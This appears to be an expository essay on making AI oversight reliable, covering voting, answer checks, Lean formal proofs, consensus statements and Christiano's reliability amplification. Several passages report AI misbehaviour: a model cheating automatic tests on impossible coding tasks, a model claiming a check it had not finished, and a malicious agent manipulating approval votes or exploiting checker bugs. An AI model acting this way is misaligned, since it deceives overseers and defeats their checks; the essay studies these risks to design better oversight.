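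Cross-checks can be easier to answer when the claims are numerical. A population of 40,000 using 150 litres each per day must use 6,000 cubic metres in total, so a mistake in any one of these figures breaks the multiplication. If separate overseers find the number of households and the use per household, multiplying those should give the same total. When the two products match each other but not the reported total, the total is probably wrong. When only one product fails to match the total, one of its factors is probably wrong. Most claims in a paragraph of advice are not related this exactly.

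### Repeated votes on yes-or-no questions

A fixed list of claims removes the problems of extraction and matching, but the votes themselves may still be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that give a yes or no on whether AI-generated work meets a stated requirement, or rubric item. Its benchmark contains 2,458 judgments about research reports and records of coding work, with human labels as the standard. The researchers had removed items that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so these are favourable cases for voting.

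They asked six models for repeated judgments on a fifth of the items. For coding work, a vote of nine improved the scores of five models by 0.6 to 4.0 points compared with a single judgment. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, first gained slightly and then got worse:

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall score, in points | 0 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Percentage correct on items it usually got wrong | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

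The model was right more often than not on 80.2 percent of the items, and a vote of seven brought its accuracy on these to 99.6 percent. On the other 19.8 percent it was usually wrong, so voting confirmed its systematic errors.

Peng and colleagues sorted the items into these two groups using the same nine judgments that they then counted as votes. An item entered the second group because most of its nine judgments were wrong, so the sorting guarantees the figure of zero for nine votes. It probably also exaggerates the decline at seven votes. The fall in the overall score doesn't depend on the grouping. That fall is larger than the change in the share of correct answers would suggest, probably because the score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, even though unmet ones were much rarer in the coding work.

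For coding work, all six models did worse when one request contained four or five requirements, although combining them would save money. Three of the strongest models made mostly different mistakes, and the sets of items they got wrong overlapped by an average of 16 percent for research reports and 21 percent for coding. A vote among different models might therefore correct errors that one model repeats, but the experiments tested voting only with repeated judgments by the same model.

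## Checking an answer instead of comparing answers

Communication systems often detect errors without trying to correct them. A computer that receives a damaged packet of data usually discards it, and the sender sends it again. Detection needs less distance between codewords than correction does, because the receiver only has to notice the damage, not work out the original message.

An answer tree could use the same method by checking each answer and asking again when one fails, so the answers wouldn't have to match. If ten people name ten different works by Beethoven, a program can look up each one in a catalogue. It also doesn't matter if a wrong answer differs from a right one by a single word. The method only needs a test that right answers usually pass and wrong answers usually fail. MAKER used a crude test of this kind when it discarded malformed replies.

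### How much a check improves the answers

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, α the chance that the check rejects a right answer, and β the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A program asks the question again and again until an answer passes. On each attempt, a right answer arrives and passes with probability p(1 − α), and a wrong answer arrives and passes with probability (1 − p)β. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted answers that are right is

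p(1 − α) / (p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β).

Suppose half of all answers are right, and the check rejects 10 percent of right answers and accepts 1 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99 percent, and the program needs 2.2 attempts on average to get an answer that passes. If only one answer in 20 is right, the same check still brings the share to 83 percent, after about 18 attempts. A vote would fail on that question if any wrong answer were more common than the right one.

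False rejections mostly slow the process down. If α rises from 10 to 50 percent in the first example, the share falls only from 98.9 to 98.0 percent, but the average number of attempts rises to about four. False acceptances do more harm, since raising β from 1 to 10 percent lowers the share from 98.9 to 90 percent.

In the tree of 10,000 nodes where each overseer errs once in a thousand answers, adding the original check at every node reduces the chance of failure from near certainty to about 11 percent. This takes only 11 percent more answers, plus the work of checking. Voting among three overseers reduces the chance of failure to 3 percent, but it takes three times as many answers and a reliable way to compare them.

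Running the same check twice may not catch more wrong answers. A check usually accepts a wrong answer because of something it never examines, and it won't examine that the second time either. If a check accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent between runs, only one wrong answer in 10,000 will pass twice. But if the same 1 percent pass every time, repeating the check never catches more than 99 percent. Only a different check that examines what the first one misses can catch more.

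Persistence can also be harmful when nobody can answer a question correctly, because p is then 0 and every answer that passes is wrong. With β at 1 percent, the program would accept a wrong answer after about 100 attempts on average. A limit of ten attempts reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 10 percent. The limit has little effect on easier questions, since one with p = 0.5 goes unanswered only 0.2 percent of the time.

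### Agreement as a weak check

When a program has no other way to test an answer, it can rely on agreement, accepting an answer only if enough overseers give it and otherwise reporting that it has no answer. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this rule with language models in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*. They define yield as the share of questions that receive an answer, and trust as the share of those answers that are right. They prove that requiring more agreement never increases the yield or the number of questions answered correctly, so the only possible gain is in trust.

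When 50 copies of Llama3-70B answered multiplication problems, stricter thresholds raised trust from 0.61 to 0.88. In another test, a smaller Llama model read 500 reports on heart patients and judged how badly a valve leaked. Trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93.

Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Take two questions on which half of all overseers give wrong answers that nobody else gives. On the first question, another 40 percent give the right answer and 10 percent give the same tempting wrong one. On the second, 20 percent give the right answer and 30 percent the tempting one. With five overseers, the results in percent are:

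| Votes needed | First question: yield | First question: trust | Second question: yield | Second question: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 32.6 | 97.4 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 8.8 | 99.5 | 3.8 | 17.9 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 11.6 |

On the second question, a stricter threshold makes an accepted answer less likely to be right. Abstaining therefore protects against scattered errors but not systematic ones. It still requires an equivalence test. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues limited their study to questions with one correct answer and excluded fully open-ended requests.

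### Quotations and arithmetic

Checking an answer against its source text or a fresh calculation is a stronger test than comparing it with other answers. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models write analysis tasks, with reference answers, from financial and legal documents. A program searches the source for every quotation and recomputes all the arithmetic. About 6 percent of the models' outputs in finance and 9 percent in law contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the source. The system rejected these outputs and had the models redo them.

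This check catches almost every invented quotation, but it accepts any real one, including one that doesn't support the claim. One of the tasks concerns SouthState, a bank whose allowance for loan losses rose 33 percent between December 2024 and June 2025. An analyst could quote both amounts exactly, calculate the increase correctly and conclude that the bank's loans had become riskier. But total loans grew 39 percent over the same period, so the allowance fell as a share of loans. A program that checks quotations and arithmetic would find nothing wrong with the analyst's answer.

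To catch such mistakes, the system has a second model work out the answer from the same evidence without seeing the first model's conclusions. A third model compares the two results. This goes back to comparing answers, which is practical here because each answer includes a fixed list of values and categories. The comparison exposed defects in 5.9 percent of the finance candidates and 16.2 percent of the law candidates.

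Chen and colleagues also tested whether reading an answer critically would work as well as comparing answers. They took 133 defects that the comparison had found and gave the flawed analyses to two model inspectors, one after the other. The inspectors identified 57 percent of the defects, partly identified 11 percent and missed 32 percent. They often missed cases where an analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported a different answer. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a check that accepts 32 percent of wrong answers would raise the share of right answers among those accepted from 50 to only 74 percent. The test favours the comparison, though, because it left out defects that only an inspector would have noticed.

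A model can also claim to have finished a check when it hasn't. When the researchers had the open model Qwen3.8-27B redo individual steps, it read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters and reported that the text matched the source exactly. The full system used stronger models and several further reviews, but human experts still found substantive problems in 12 of 186 finance tasks and one of 50 law tasks.

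### A proof of 17 million lines

Formal proof is the strongest check available for a long answer. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in special languages, of which Lean is the most popular, and a program called the kernel checks every step.

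On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They gave four reasons:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it carefully.
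2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Checkers could verify the proof without comparing it with another one. Voting on the text would be hopeless, because two mathematicians would never write the same 17 million lines. The only exact comparison was between two versions of the statement, which is very short. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. One checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes on 64.

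A proof checker has a small chance of accepting a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of the proof, and nanoda checked that part but missed a different kind of error in it.

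Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more bugs in the kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Two different checkers can therefore catch some of the errors that the other misses, but someone who searches for a false proof that both accept can still find one.

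Con-leche reduces this risk further because it comes with a proof of its own. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, assuming that set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs the checker, so developers translated con-leche into another programming language, where the same bugs are unlikely. This work guards against the possibility that AI systems might look for such bugs instead of proving what people ask them to prove. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly told to.

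### Whether the formal statement says what the writer meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Checking that the statement matches the original question still requires comparing meanings. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

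A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous if it makes the statement easier to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

The statement can also be too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had agreed on its statement before anyone had a proof.

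AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI is less reliable at translating statements faithfully into formal language. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. The paper's own system produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two language models judged only 57.7 percent to be both valid and faithful. Letting the system see Lean's error messages produced many more valid translations, but nearly half of the additional ones were unfaithful.

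A system that revises its translation in response to error messages can remove the mistake that the check should expose. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the literal translation, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's error without reporting it.

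Each new safeguard can still miss other errors. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first five translations were all empty files, which Lean accepts because they contain no errors. After the researchers ruled out empty files, the system produced correct definitions but left out the theorem. A later translation contained only half of the theorem.

Writers sometimes don't write exactly what they mean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful translation has to add that the set isn't empty, since an empty set has no maximum. Mathematicians take this condition for granted, but a word-for-word translation would leave it out and be false. In a pilot study of graduate-level statements, 19 percent of translations differed in meaning from the original.

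In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often ordinary sentences cause problems. They also found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not follow the argument in the prose version. The mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, because any valid proof is enough to establish it, but it would matter to an overseer who wanted to know whether a particular written argument was sound.

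For most questions in an answer tree, a formal proof could check only part of the answer. Lean can prove that if 40,000 people each use 150 litres of water a day, their total daily use is 5,400 cubic metres below a limit of 11,400. It can't prove that they use 150 litres, which someone has to check by reading the meters.

### Questions with no reliable test

Many of the most important questions in supervising AI have no dependable check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but the difficult ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed.

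The main example is a plan to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. The research should produce an estimate of the chance that the new system is pursuing a hidden goal. The most direct test would be to give the system an opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does, but that is too dangerous. So researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty in artificial situations, and judge how strong that evidence is.

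The formula for retrying still applies to such questions, but nobody knows β. To measure it, researchers need answers they know are wrong, and the most worrying errors are those that reviewers can't recognise. Bowkis and colleagues add that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates their remaining mistakes among those that reviewers miss. A check can therefore become less reliable as systems get better at passing it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat the automatic tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. Since p was 0 for these tasks, any answer that passed was wrong.

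Science has often corrected mistaken judgements without a reliable test at the start. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. This kind of detection and retry, spread over several decades, works when a mistake does little harm before someone finds it, which may not be true of a decision to release a dangerous AI system.

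People can split a question that has no test into parts and check some of them. For the question "Is the pipeline plan harmless?", a program can calculate whether the pipe is wide enough, a laboratory can test the water, and a clerk can look up the permit. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true of difficult safety research. Some parts will still need judgement, such as how much a water test in March shows about the water in August. Someone also has to decide whether the list of parts covers every serious harm.

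VADE shows that checks can work for fairly open questions, but it works out an answer first, writes the question last, and drops candidates whose sources don't support a unique answer. Overseers lack this advantage because they start with a question and can't replace it with one that is easier to check.

Combining the parts is also difficult, because their errors may share a cause. Suppose ten checks each have a 20 percent chance of missing a particular harm. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten million times. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all fail if it is false, they have at least a 5 percent chance of all missing the harm.

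## Having the answerers agree on one answer

Committees seldom settle a question by comparing essays. Their members talk, put forward proposals and vote. In 2016, Christiano suggested doing the same inside an answer tree, and called the method reliability amplification. For a single decision it has five steps:

1. Choose three agents at random. An agent can be a person or a model that imitates one.
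2. Let them discuss the question for a while.
3. Ask each agent to propose an action, such as a reply to the question.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent votes for as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Take the proposal with the most votes, and choose at random if there is a tie.

The proposals don't have to match. An agent who wants a pipeline can also vote for another agent's new well.

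Christiano was more concerned with agents that try to do harm than with slips in arithmetic. In his model, each agent is bad with probability ε, whatever the question. If some questions made most agents bad, voting would make failure on those questions more likely, as it does with any systematic error.

### One bad agent out of three

If all three agents are good, any of their proposals will do. If two or three are bad, they can outvote the rest, but this happens with a probability of only about 3ε². The method therefore depends on what happens when exactly one agent is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε. Let f be the chance that the group then picks the bad proposal. The group's total chance of failure is about

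3εf + 3ε².

Picking one of the three proposals at random gives f = 1/3 and a failure rate of about ε, which is no better than a single agent's. To improve on this, the good agents have to recognise good proposals better than chance.

Suppose a good agent always approves its own proposal, approves the other good one with probability g, and approves the bad one with probability b. The bad agent votes only for itself. Counting the possible votes and ties gives

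f = (1 − b)²(1 − g)²/3 + 2b(1 − b)(1 − g + g²/3) + b².

| Good agents approve the other good proposal (g) | Good agents approve the bad proposal (b) | The bad proposal wins (f) | Group's failure rate for small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 1.7ε |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.9ε |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.24ε |
| 99% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.02ε |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3ε² |

Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would reduce the error. Under this voting rule a small advantage isn't enough, because the bad agent gains by withholding its approval from the others. The error falls to about ε² only in the best case, when good agents never misjudge a proposal. In the tree of 10,000 nodes with ε = 0.001, the chance of failure is 3 percent in the best case, 21 percent in the row above it and 91 percent in the row above that.

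Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tried approval voting with groups of three language-model agents. The groups failed to agree on a solution in 59 percent of cases, because the agents tended to approve every proposal, which produced ties. A bad agent could exploit this by approving only its own proposal. If the two good agents approve all three proposals, the bad one wins with three votes to two for each of the others.

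Christiano's agents talk before they make proposals, which may be the wrong order. Kaesberg and colleagues found that longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy on one set of reasoning questions, and that having each agent write a draft before any discussion improved results by up to 3.3 points. The effect of discussion also depends on the agents' ability. *L-MAD* (2026) compared voting with negotiation on legal questions. Models with about 8 billion parameters did better when they worked separately and voted, because they often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning when negotiating, even if it was flawed. Models with 30 billion or more parameters generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion.

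### A plan that others can carry on

An overseer usually makes a series of decisions, and voting on each one separately may not work. Suppose three overseers have to ask 20 subquestions about the town's water supply. One has a pipeline in mind, another a well and the third rationing, and each proposes a sensible first question for its own plan. If the question about the pipeline's route wins, only the first overseer knows what to ask next, so the group depends on that overseer for the remaining steps. If an overseer goes wrong at each step with probability 0.001, the series fails about 2 percent of the time. If the others could carry on the plan, voting at each step could at best reduce that to about 0.006 percent.

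The agents therefore need a shared plan that does the same job as the plan any one of them could have made alone. Christiano adds that it would be enough for each pair of agents to share a plan, as long as the third could arbitrate if one of them later failed.

MAKER had no such difficulty with the Towers of Hanoi, because each prompt contained everything the next call needed. A plan for a town's water supply, by contrast, would be a prose document, and the agents would have to agree on it before they could vote on the steps.

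Christiano's method has two further conditions, one of which is that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence in a discussion with two humans would probably persuade them, even though it has only one of the three votes. A cleverer bad agent can also do harm without getting its own proposal chosen, by casting the deciding vote between the two good agents' proposals. If each of those proposals has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that only the bad agent can see, it can vote for whichever one is flawed and raise the chance of failure to about 2 percent.

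The other condition is that the agents have enough time left to think. An overseer with fifteen minutes for a question now has to read two other proposals, criticise them and defend its own. Voting thus makes the group more reliable but less capable, while building a larger tree makes it more capable but less reliable. Suppose one step of tree-building adds capability Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, and one round of voting costs capability Δ and divides the error rate by R. Cancelling the added errors takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, so the combination makes progress only if

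Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With ten subanswers per node, R′ is about 10. If good agents approve 90 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, R is about 4.2, so each step of tree-building needs about 1.6 rounds of voting. In the best case R is 1/(3ε), which grows as errors become rarer, so voting easily offsets the tree-building once ε is small. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that some way of building the tree would meet the condition.

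### A list made for one question

Asking for proposals first creates a finite set of answers for that one question. With three proposals, the possible votes are 1, 2 and 3, and a program can count them exactly. Approval voting also works when two proposals have the same meaning, because a voter can approve both.

Like a form with fixed options, the list has no gap between its good and bad entries, so a careless voter can approve a bad one. The list may also contain no good entries.

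*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the chance that the list contains a good entry, from identifiability, the chance of telling that entry from the others. The paper proves that coverage alone can't provide identifiability, using a construction much like the case of 99 good answers and one bad one.

They also prove that a weak ability to compare entries can be enough. If a judge picks the better of two entries with probability at least 1/2 + σ, and its judgements are independent, the majority of r judgements is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). Reducing this bound to one in a thousand takes 346 judgements if the judge is right 60 percent of the time, and 39 if it is right 80 percent of the time.

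In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, tried to repair faults in real software. One attempt succeeded on 67.0 percent of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0 percent. A system of model judges that couldn't see the final tests reached 76.4 percent by choosing among the eight. In 89 percent of the tasks that still failed, none of the eight attempts worked, so better judging could not have helped. Doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one working repair only to 79.2 percent.

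Judges also need relevant information. When they could look at the rest of the software, their advantage σ on repairs from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the success rate rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent. An overseer who sees only three short proposals may be in the same position as judges without that access.

In their preliminary version of MAKER for open-ended steps, Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote on a list of proposals. One type of agent proposes ways to split a task into two simpler tasks and combine the results. The system collects 2k − 1 proposals, and other agents vote on them. The first proposal to get k votes wins, or the one with the most votes if none reaches k. The system solves the simpler tasks in the same way and holds another vote on how to combine the answers.

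With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, this version multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly once k was large enough, and reached 95 percent accuracy on six-digit numbers. The agents had to choose how to split each problem, which the million-move puzzle did not require. But multiplication still has one right answer, and a good way to split it is easy to recognise, so the experiment shows little about choosing between plans for a town.

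### One model that reads all the answers

A simpler method, from *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023), puts eight answers into one prompt and asks one model which is most consistent with the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L got 90.2 percent right with this method, compared with 90.4 percent for an ordinary vote on the final answers and 82.9 percent for choosing an answer at random. The method also helped on questions designed to invite common misconceptions, where exact voting was impossible. It raised the share of truthful answers to 67.7 percent, from 62.9 percent for a random choice.

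More copies make a true repetition code more reliable, but adding answers here also makes the task harder for the model that reads them. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when they went from eight answers to sixteen, and suggested that the model had trouble with long prompts and with counting. Ontalvilla and colleagues later found a similar drop on programming problems, from 70.0 percent accuracy with eight candidates to 67.5 percent with 128, using Llama 8B. At 256 candidates, the prompt was too long for the model.

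Newer methods train the model that reads the answers or give it more to do. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read eight solutions and write a final one, rewarding it when its answer was correct. The system in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reasons over the records of several long attempts by AI agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with eight attempts per task.

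| Source | Tasks | One attempt | Majority vote | Model that reads all eight | Right answer among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 35.7 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | HMMT 2025, another competition | 22.8 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 44.3 |
| *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* | Long tasks for AI agents | 30.0 | 32.8 | 47.9 | 56.1 |

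Unlike a majority vote, these readers can choose a right answer when a wrong one is more common. They can also write an answer that isn't on the list. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model received only wrong solutions to a geometry problem, combined their useful steps and found the right answer, 510.

The gain on AIME 2025 came from training, since the same model without it scored 44.9 percent, slightly below the majority vote. The mix of training examples also mattered. Training only on cases where the majority was wrong gave 46.1 percent, perhaps because the model never practised keeping a correct majority answer. Training also requires problems with known answers, which the hardest questions in an answer tree don't have.

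A reader that can overrule the majority will sometimes do so wrongly. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the auditor recovered 65.35 percent of the outvoted right answers on GSM8K, but gave a right answer in only 97.28 percent of the cases where the majority was already right. It therefore beats a majority vote only if there is more than about one outvoted right answer for every 24 right majorities. On problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, the rates were 81.82 and 91.67 percent, so it needs more than about one for every ten. *PoTRE* (2026) reports lower recovery rates, between 22 and 41 percent.

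If overseers each err independently once in a thousand times, they would almost never outvote a right answer, so an auditor like this would do far more harm than good. The auditor is more useful on hard questions where the majority is often wrong.

### Statements for a divided group

People who disagree can also settle on a common text. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for small groups of people with different political opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A program then combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze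 method, which picks the statement that would beat every other in a two-way vote, if there is one.

The participants then rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election, which chose among many drafts, contributed most to this success, more than drafting any one statement well.

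This is encouraging for Christiano's method, since people who began with different views arrived at one text within a time that an answer tree might allow. But the study measured endorsement, and a question about the voting age has no agreed right answer to compare the text with. Three overseers could all endorse a statement that omits the point they disagree on, even if the node above needs that point.

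The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views too much weight. In a group of three with one bad agent, the bad agent is the minority, so extra weight for its objections would help it. That weight would equally help a lone overseer who had noticed a real mistake.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Another option is to keep several statements. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing sets of statements guaranteed to represent a group's opinions proportionally. An overseer could receive such a set, but with three versions of each of ten subanswers, they would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to consider.

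### The reader who decides

The reader that merges the proposals or picks the winner can also make mistakes. If it errs with probability δ at each of N nodes, it makes Nδ errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. Collecting more answers at each node improves the list but leaves δ unchanged, or raises it if the longer list confuses the reader. If the auditor's error rate of 2.72 percent on majorities that were already right applied at each of 10,000 nodes, about 270 errors would remain on average.

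Von Neumann's circuits also need one last, fallible organ to read the final bundle if the result must be a single bit, and that bit can never be more reliable than the organ. But a circuit has only one such single point of failure, because every earlier stage passes on a whole bundle, while a tree that reduces the answers to one text at every node has N of them.

Copying the readers would help only if a program can combine their results. A program can count the votes of three readers who each pick a number from the same list, but if each reader writes a merged answer, someone has to merge the three new texts. If each reader picks wrongly 2.72 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong less than twice in a million times, and the expected number of errors in 10,000 nodes falls from about 270 to 0.02. This is the protection of a repetition code, and it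 is available only when readers choose from a list. The group can then no longer produce an answer like 510, which no single attempt contained.

This gain is limited when the judges share a weakness. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment with software repairs, judging each pair of candidates once gave a success rate of 75.5 percent, and judging each pair three times gave 76.2 percent. Further judgements added little, although the candidates included a working repair for 79.0 percent of the tasks. In most cases where a working repair was available but not chosen, the judges probably kept preferring the same faulty one.
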